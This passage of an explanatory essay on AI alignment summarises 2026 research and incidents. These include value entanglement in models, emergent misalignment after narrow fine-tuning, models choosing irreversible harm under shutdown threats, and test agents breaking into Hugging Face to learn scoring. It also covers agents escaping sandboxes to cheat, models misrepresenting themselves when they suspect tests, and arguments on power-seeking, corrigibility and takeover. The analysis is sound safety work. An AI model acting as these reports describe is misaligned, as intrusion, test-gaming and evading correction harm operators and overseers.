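People use "good" for kind acts, correct sentences and expensive watches without confusing them. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models also distinguish these kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with different amounts of bad grammar. In a second set, each sentence mentioned an object in the background, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. The grammar and the price had no bearing on whether the action was right.

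Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was much higher in several models, including Gemma 3 27B, at 0.40. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Its ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with morality, but at most 0.30 with the real prices.

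Moral content distorted the models' ratings of grammar and economic value, but their moral ratings closely matched people's, with correlations above 0.9. The largest commercial models didn't show this distortion in their answers, though some of their smaller versions did for economic value. The results show that a model can give the right answers about one kind of good while its concept of that good interferes with its judgements about another. For example, a system that graded job applications might mark down a well-written letter because it honestly described a crime. The results are not evidence that models have an alien concept of moral good.

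Cho and colleagues also found the overlap inside the models. They identified a pattern of internal activity that tracked morality. When they reversed it while Qwen 2.5 7B rated economic value, the correlation between its ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Models trained only to predict text, the first stage of training, showed the same overlap. The overlap may therefore come from ordinary language, in which people use the word "good" for all these things.

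### Living things and business targets

Research on animacy shows that models can usually tell people from things, but provides little evidence of what they would sacrifice to protect a living thing. In *Beyond the greenwash* (October 2026), Northen and Wang tested this with decisions about running an operation. Each decision had at least one option that was good for everyone and at least one that did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They kept the exact texts secret so that developers couldn't train on them, but a typical choice might be whether to drain a marsh to meet a quarterly target.

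The test presented each decision to a model at six levels of pressure. The lowest was neutral. Higher levels made a business target the only measure of success, threatened to shut the model down, or told it to ignore side effects. The table shows how often three versions of Qwen3 30B chose the irreversible harm in 22 scenarios: an ordinary version and two copies that had extra training on documents about choices that benefit people, nature and AI systems together.

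| Model | No pressure | Threat of shutdown | Told to ignore side effects | Maximum pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0% | 14% | 64% | 77% |
| Copy with the lightest extra training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Copy with the heaviest extra training | 0% | 5% | 23% | 32% |

The ordinary model looked safe until the pressure increased, so asking a system simple questions about the environment is a seriously flawed way to judge it. The model mostly followed its instructions, which told it to put the target first, rather than pursuing a strange goal of its own. Its values may have included some concern for the environment, but not enough to override those instructions.

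The extra training is a hopeful sign, since about 560 documents, mixed with more general text, made a large difference. It is less clear why heavier training worked less well. Northen and Wang ran each test only once, and a software update changed the ordinary model's overall score by about a fifth, so differences between the trained copies could easily be less reliable than they look. These problems are much less likely to account for the difference between the ordinary model and the lightly trained copy.

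Northen and Wang also tested 21 models that companies offer to customers. They scored each model from 0, if it never chose irreversible harm, to 1, if it always did. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.927, and two leading models scored 0. Six models made choices that did not match the concern they stated, five were consistent, and ten gave no usable statement of concern. Northen and Wang warn that Claude models wrote the scenarios under human direction, which might have helped other Claude models do well.

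These scenarios do not test whether a system values other life, such as algae, over people. In them, draining the marsh counts as a loss, but a system with a strange concept of life might protect the marsh and then flood the village to extend it. A separate set of 64 scenarios did include options that helped one group (people, nature or AI systems) while harming another. But Northen and Wang do not report which group the models sacrificed, leaving that analysis to later work, so it is unclear whether a model would give up the village for the marsh.

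### How easily values shift

A small amount of training can also make a model's values worse. In the insecure-code experiment described earlier, models trained to write unsafe programs began to express a wish to harm people. This is an example of **emergent misalignment**, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour brings out bad behaviour in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of ordinary questions, such as what to do about boredom, while the original model gave none. With the more recent GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. Weaker models hardly changed.

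Training on other bad examples, such as poor medical advice and even lists of numbers with sinister associations, had similar effects. The problem also appeared in a model that had never been trained as an assistant, so it doesn't depend on how one company trains assistants to be polite. Stopping the training early didn't easily fix the problem, because the model's harmful answers and its skill at the narrow task developed too closely together.

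This supports the third premise, that people couldn't reliably teach a system their values, because it shows that training can change a model's behaviour far beyond what the trainer intended. A company that trained a model on careless medical advice might also change how the model talked about marriage or politics. But the researchers chose bad examples on purpose, and most of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable. The result is also poor evidence for the alien drives that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed", and much of it sounds like a film villain.

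It isn't clear why the behaviour spreads. Cho and colleagues suggest that different kinds of bad behaviour may already be close together inside a model, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the others. If so, good lessons might also spread, which would fit the effect of the extra training on the marsh scenarios. A model's values could then be easier both to improve and to damage.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

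In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main goal seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers. It warned that its investigators had relied heavily on AI tools, which often made mistakes, to read a very large body of records.

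The agents' motive is at least easy to recognise, since a student who breaks into a school office to find out how an exam will be marked wants much the same thing. Training is an obvious possible source. When a system spends much of its training earning scores, and learning about the scorer helps it earn them, training can strengthen a habit of looking for the scorer. On this reading, the attack was a by-product of training, and the agents wanted the information only because it would help them pass.

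That doesn't rule out an alien goal, because Yudkowsky and Soares think alien goals are by-products of training too. Just as people enjoy sweetness without the calories, an agent might come to want information about scorers even when no score depended on it. Researchers could test this by convincing such agents that they had already passed and that nothing further would affect the result. If the agents then stopped looking, they probably wanted the information only as a means to a good score. If they kept looking even when it interfered with their other tasks, that would be better evidence of a final goal that no developer intended. METR's finding doesn't settle this, since both kinds of agent would have behaved alike in July.

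The distinction made little difference to Hugging Face at the time, but it matters for what developers should do next. An agent that seeks information only to pass a test might stop seeking it if the test no longer rewarded that, while one that seeks it for its own sake might not. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR calls for companies to record such incidents and investigate both the apparent motives and how training produced them. It also reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat.

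### From answers to conduct

A model's stated preferences may be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results, and inferred from those choices how heavily the models weighed different kinds of mistake. In medicine, a missed illness might count for more than a false alarm. The inferred weights described a model's later actions substantially better than the weights it stated. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between utility and behaviour, even though its models' stated choices fitted a single ranking well.

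A model's stated values may be worse or better than the ones it acts on. It may claim to value its own existence above people's lives but never act on the claim, or claim to love marshes but drain them. Results from situations where the model has to act, like those in "Beyond the greenwash", therefore deserve more weight than survey answers, although no real marsh was at stake in them.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Northen and Wang cite earlier research in which models misrepresented themselves after inferring that they were being evaluated. A model with bad values would have a reason to hide them during a test, so a good result is weaker evidence if the test is easy to recognise. Bad results can also mislead, because a model that takes an obviously staged test for fiction may play the villain it expects the story to need, and then behave well in real use.

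## When different values are incompatible with human flourishing

A system can have strange values and still do people no harm. The vet and the farmer wanted different things from the same cow, and both treated her infection. The fourth premise of the argument for danger is that a superintelligence's values would differ from people's in a way that destroys human flourishing. To judge that premise, we need to know how bad an outcome has to be to count as destroying human flourishing.

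### Three grades of incompatibility

The outcomes people fear from a superintelligence differ a good deal in severity:

- extinction, in which people die out
- bare survival, in which people go on living without what makes their lives good
- reduced flourishing, in which people live well but with less than they could have had

| Case | What happens to people | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | It turns them and their farmland into paperclips | Extinction |
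| Hedonistic utilitarian superintelligence | It replaces them with matter that holds more pleasure | Extinction |
| Minds devoted to becoming more intelligent | They use the river and the fields for computers | Extinction, unless they have a separate reason to leave room |
| System that sedates the villagers | They stay warm, fed and barely awake | Bare survival |
| System that builds algae ponds | They move into ever smaller settlements | Bare survival, then extinction if the ponds keep spreading |
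| Governor that pursues good* | They are healthy and safe but can't leave or change much | Bare survival for some, reduced flourishing for others |
| System that takes every galaxy but ours | They live as they like in the Milky Way | Reduced flourishing |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted goods doesn't determine how severe the harm would be, because that depends on what the machine's goal omits. A machine whose goal left out food would let people starve, while a machine whose goal left out company would keep them fed but isolated.

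Extinction and bare survival would both confirm the fourth premise. Reduced flourishing would not, because people would still have lives that went well for them. A woman who grows old among her friends has had a good life even if humans never settle other galaxies. The loss might still be enormous if our descendants could otherwise have settled a hundred billion of them.

### From indifference to competition

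Like the agent that keeps a hospital's records, Bostrom's sand-counting AI has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even though counting sand seems harmless. More electricity and more machines would let it count faster and check its total. Its count would also be more reliable without people on the beach, because they carry sand away.

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that the same is true of most final goals, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's list of things that would help with nearly all of these goals includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of the things on the list count as forms of power.

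1. Power and resources help with most final goals.
2. So a superintelligence will probably pursue them, whatever it finally wants.
3. People need some of the same land, water and energy, and they might try to switch the system off.
4. A system that is indifferent to people has no reason to hold back for their sake.

Conclusion: a superintelligence that was merely indifferent to people would compete with them, and they would lose.

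### What is useful and what is worth pursuing

J. Dmitri Gallow objects to the move from step 1 to step 2 in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion pounds would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if most intelligent agents pursue some power, it doesn't follow that they would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would like his monthly salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

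A defender can correctly reply that an indifferent system would lack Thorstad's scruples, but the argument then depends mainly on the assumption that the system is indifferent, which needs its own support. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act, but it is some evidence that such systems don't automatically treat a stated goal as the only thing that matters.

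Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay the milk. To cover desires in general, Gallow gives each possible outcome a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires, then scores her acts by weighting these numbers by the outcomes' probabilities, as Taylor's flood planners do.

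In a single decision between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more acts, a bias can appear. If the values of results follow a bell curve with a spread of *σ*, the spread of an act's value is *σ* times the square root of the sum of its results' squared probabilities. This is *σ* for an act with one certain result and half that for an act with four equally likely results, because good and bad results partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best one available, and more likely to be the worst. So Sia is slightly more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

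When one decision leads to others, Gallow finds that Sia has two more biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later. He finds none towards survival, better technology or more resources as such. If Sia is a disruptive newcomer, for example, protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence will probably end in catastrophe. But he also proves that when Sia faces a realistic choice between three acts, she has at least a 25 per cent chance of picking each one, so not knowing her desires gives us no grounds to rule out a terrible act.

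Gallow's method also treats an agent's desire for each possible world as independent of its desires for the others. A system whose goal is to make paperclips instead ranks worlds by the number of paperclips in them, and more steel almost always raises that number. If training tends to produce goals of this kind, resources will matter to more systems than desires chosen at random would suggest.

Other philosophers question different parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which would also count against Dung's footballer. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

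### What the theorems about power prove

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to support the thesis. They considered an agent that moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward in each. For most of the possible ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, the agent does best by moving to a state that leaves it more options. An agent that has been shut down can only stay shut down, so in most cases it does best by avoiding shutdown.

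Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a huge network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state consists of some harmless activity, such as counting sheep. The theorem would then imply that most shuffles favour entering Dreamland, and that developers could make a dangerous agent safe just by telling it about Dreamland. Objecting that a clever agent would see no real difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another means no longer predicting behaviour by counting options, which is the method that the theorem's conclusion about shutdown depends on.

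Tarsney's version is more general. He defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, and with what probabilities. He then imagines an agent about whose final goals we know almost nothing. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, no set of preferences is out of the question, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. Two of his results are easy to state:

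- If one option lets the agent do everything another does, and something more besides, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If the option widens what the agent can do in every direction, as a large supply of money or energy might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

But most real choices involve giving something up, and then there may be no answer to which option offers more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to one in four, leaving each of the others at one in twelve. The table shows the best chance each option gives two different agents of getting an outcome they like.

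| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine outcomes and dislikes one | 100% | 92% |
| Likes one outcome and dislikes nine | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule something out, while one that is hard to please prefers the opposite. Tarsney proves that when we know so little about agents' goals, no complete ranking of options by power could predict their choices.

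He makes an important exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. For every agent that maximises expected value, absolute power is at least as good as any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Most such agents will have reason to seek it unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. So the thesis is most worrying for a lone superintelligence that could easily take over, and we can infer much less from it about one among many rivals.

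One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense, either. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody minds. Conflict begins when they want different toppings and won't give way.

A superintelligence that seized power could harm people to different degrees. Tarsney mentions that it might use its power for a goal like making paperclips, or wipe people out or enslave them to remove a threat. It might also just take control away from them. That loss of control could be followed by anything from reduced flourishing to extinction, depending on what the system does next.

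### What destruction requires

For different values to lead to the destruction of human flourishing in this way, the system needs roughly four things:

- A long-term goal about the world. A system that only wants to finish today's timetable gains little from power that would take years to acquire.
- A goal it can never fully satisfy, so that more resources always help.
- Hard optimisation, which means searching for the highest-scoring option, however strange, instead of settling for one that is good enough.
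- The power to prevail over anyone who resists.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would meet the second condition almost by default. They argue that an AI system with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, which it could always satisfy a bit better "by using up a little more matter and energy". Carlsmith replies that one ambitious preference need not determine what the system does. He weighs a system's ambition against how content it is with its best peaceful option, how averse it is to the means of taking over, and how much it fears failing. A slight ambition would be enough only if these other factors gave the system almost no reason to hold back.

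The system that liked ripples shows how much the danger to humans depends on whether a goal can be satisfied. Suppose it runs the reservoirs above a village, and its goal is for a certain pattern to cross the water every evening, for ever. It plans superbly and could defeat an army, but it only has to open two sluices for a minute to make the pattern. It then has nothing more to gain until the next evening. The villagers still get their water, and the system's alien goal, hard optimisation and overwhelming power do them no harm.

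Suppose the system also aims to make the pattern as reliable as possible. The sluices work on 999 evenings in 1,000. A spare motor raises this to 9,999 in 10,000, a fence around the dam raises it further, and removing the villagers, who might one day drain the reservoir, raises it again. Some doubt always remains, so a goal that seemed easy to satisfy can never be fully met. If 999 evenings in 1,000 were enough, the system would have no reason to add the motor.

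### Systems that accept correction

Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so that they could safely let it shape the whole future even if it accepted no correction. Carlsmith thinks developers shouldn't try to build one yet. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, though it would then do good things with it, and any flaw in its values might be disastrous. He would rather developers build corrigible systems, which follow instructions safely and don't resist shutdown or retraining.

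Corrigibility would make a strange concept of life much less dangerous. If an official finds a farm under water in the second year of the algae project and tells the system to stop, a corrigible system will drain the field. It may still think the pond was doing better than the farm, but its mistake will have ruined one harvest rather than a whole country.

Such a system must evaluate what it is doing now, not only the results. Carlsmith compares it to a person who won't lie even if refusing today will lead her to tell five lies later. Likewise, the system should check whether an action follows its instructions, and should obey an order to shut down even though it will then obey no more orders. He thinks a concept that differs slightly from the human one is safer when it is used to reject forbidden actions. That task is more like recognising a cat in an unusual photograph, which a program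 can do without being able to produce the most catlike image possible.

The main objection is that a system can obey every prohibition and still pursue the result people wanted to prevent. If the official forbids it to flood farmland, it raises the water table until the crops fail and the farmers sell. If she forbids that too, it finds another way. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Absolute prohibitions don't solve it, and a system that put infinite weight on never lying might become so cautious about saying anything false that it was useless. He hopes that good instructions, limits on what a system can do, and help from other AI systems will be enough at moderate levels of ability, but he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are cleverer than people and have alien drives. People also have to notice that something is wrong, which would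 be hard for the official with the algae ponds because she received a favorable report every year.

### Cheap goals and small shares

Developers could instead try to remove the motive for conflict. If a system wants only a high score, they can give it one whenever it behaves acceptably. This might have worked with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, if they only wanted to pass the test. A satisfied system would have little to gain from a risky attempt to seize control. If it also cared about being helpful, it could concentrate on that.

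Satisfying one of a system's wants may leave a worse one to guide its behavior. A system that mostly wants high scores and slightly wants to rule the country will work for the scores until someone gives them to it, and then it may try to rule. It would also have to trust its developers to keep their promise of high scores. If it were strong enough to take over safely, it might prefer to guarantee the scores itself rather than rely on people who could change their minds. A guaranteed score could also make it put less effort into its work.

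Even a superintelligence that always wanted more resources might leave people some, because they need so little. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and lose almost no energy.

Yudkowsky replies that a system that cares nothing for people has no reason to give up even that much sunlight, just as a billionaire doesn't give money to every stranger who asks for a tiny fraction of his fortune. This is a good answer if the system is completely indifferent, but if it cares about people even slightly, how little it would have to give up starts to matter. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that a state can seek power without obliterating every competitor, since it may also give some weight to the welfare of people in other states.

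But the sunlight people need may matter less to a superintelligence than the threat they pose. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival. A system that left a gap in its solar collectors to spare people might therefore also forbid them to build computers, watch them constantly, or keep them in a reserve. They would survive, but whether they flourished would depend on how much freedom the system left them.

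### Care for people and interest in a living planet

A more direct remedy is to make the system care about people. Rafizadeh reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested building in "maternal instincts". A mother is far more capable than her baby and still values its well-being, so the proposal doesn't depend on people controlling the system. It also offers people more than a small share of sunlight, because a mother wants her child to do well, not only to survive.

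*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, an essay about giving such drives to a hypothetical AI modelled on the human brain, describes how sympathy, understood as pleasure in other people's pleasure, might lead a powerful system to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. People also have drives that hold sympathy in check, including a wish for approval and pride in respecting what others want. The author worries that these might depend on some chance of getting caught, which a superintelligence wouldn't face, but thinks pride in one's own honesty could survive without it.

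Even a caring system could fail to protect human flourishing if it had an odd concept of who deserves care. People feel sympathy for their families, usually none for bacteria, and sometimes a little for teddy bears. A system that extended sympathy too widely might spend a hospital's budget on the welfare of toys, and one that extended it too narrowly might care no more about villagers than we do about bacteria.

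Mothers also decide when their children go to bed. This doesn't ruin the children's lives, partly because children grow up and start deciding for themselves. But people might never catch up with a superintelligence. If it treated the baker with bad knees, however tenderly, as a five-year-old for the rest of her life, she would lose much of what she valued. Hinton's proposal therefore requires a superintelligence that can care for people as a mother does and still let adults make their own mistakes.

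The journalist Andrew Revkin suggests that a superintelligence might want to keep the Earth thriving and full of different species, including people, even if it felt no affection for us. AI systems need energy and information, and a living planet will always contain and produce more information than a dead one.

A system might need only a detailed survey and simulations to learn all it wanted, though it might find that nothing could simulate a whole forest accurately. Even if it had to keep studying living things, its interest in information wouldn't protect human flourishing. Revkin notes that extinction is one of the processes that generate biological novelty. Wars and epidemics are informative too, and a system that valued people as data might learn more from a few unhappy villages than from another contented one. A biologist fascinated by an ant colony can still flood half of it to see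 what the ants do. This argument gives a superintelligence some reason to keep people alive, but hardly any to let them live well.

### A good future without people

Some people would not regard our replacement as a disaster. In *Mind Children* (1988) the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and looked forward to their taking over from us. Thorstad mentions the argument that a future without humanity would not be a catastrophe, because our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

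1. What makes a future good is that there are lives in it that go well, whatever species they belong to.
2. Non-human minds could have such lives, with love, discovery and music of their own.
3. There could be far more of them than of us, and their lives could be better.

Conclusion: a future without people could be at least as good as one with them.

This is hard to dismiss. Few people think a kind and brilliant alien would matter less because its ancestors weren't human. Parents are usually glad if their children surpass them, and humanity might one day choose to make way for its creations without anyone being forced to.

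The value of a future in which new minds replace us depends heavily on whether they are conscious. If nothing can go well or badly for them, a universe full of their machinery may have no more value than an empty one. How they replace us also matters. Someone who accepts all three steps can still think it is wrong to kill humans to make room for happier minds, just as it would be wrong to kill a gloomy family and give their house to a cheerful one.

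The view changes the standard for judging the future from whether people live well to whether anyone does. By that standard, a world where the only minds left are sedated people might be worse than one where humans are extinct and other minds flourish. But the view gives us no reason to expect that a superintelligence with strange values would create flourishing minds. The sand-counter, for example, would leave behind only a beach and a count of its grains. Even if a system did fill the fields with computers holding ten thousand joyful minds for every villager, its values would still rule out human flourishing, as in the hedonium case.
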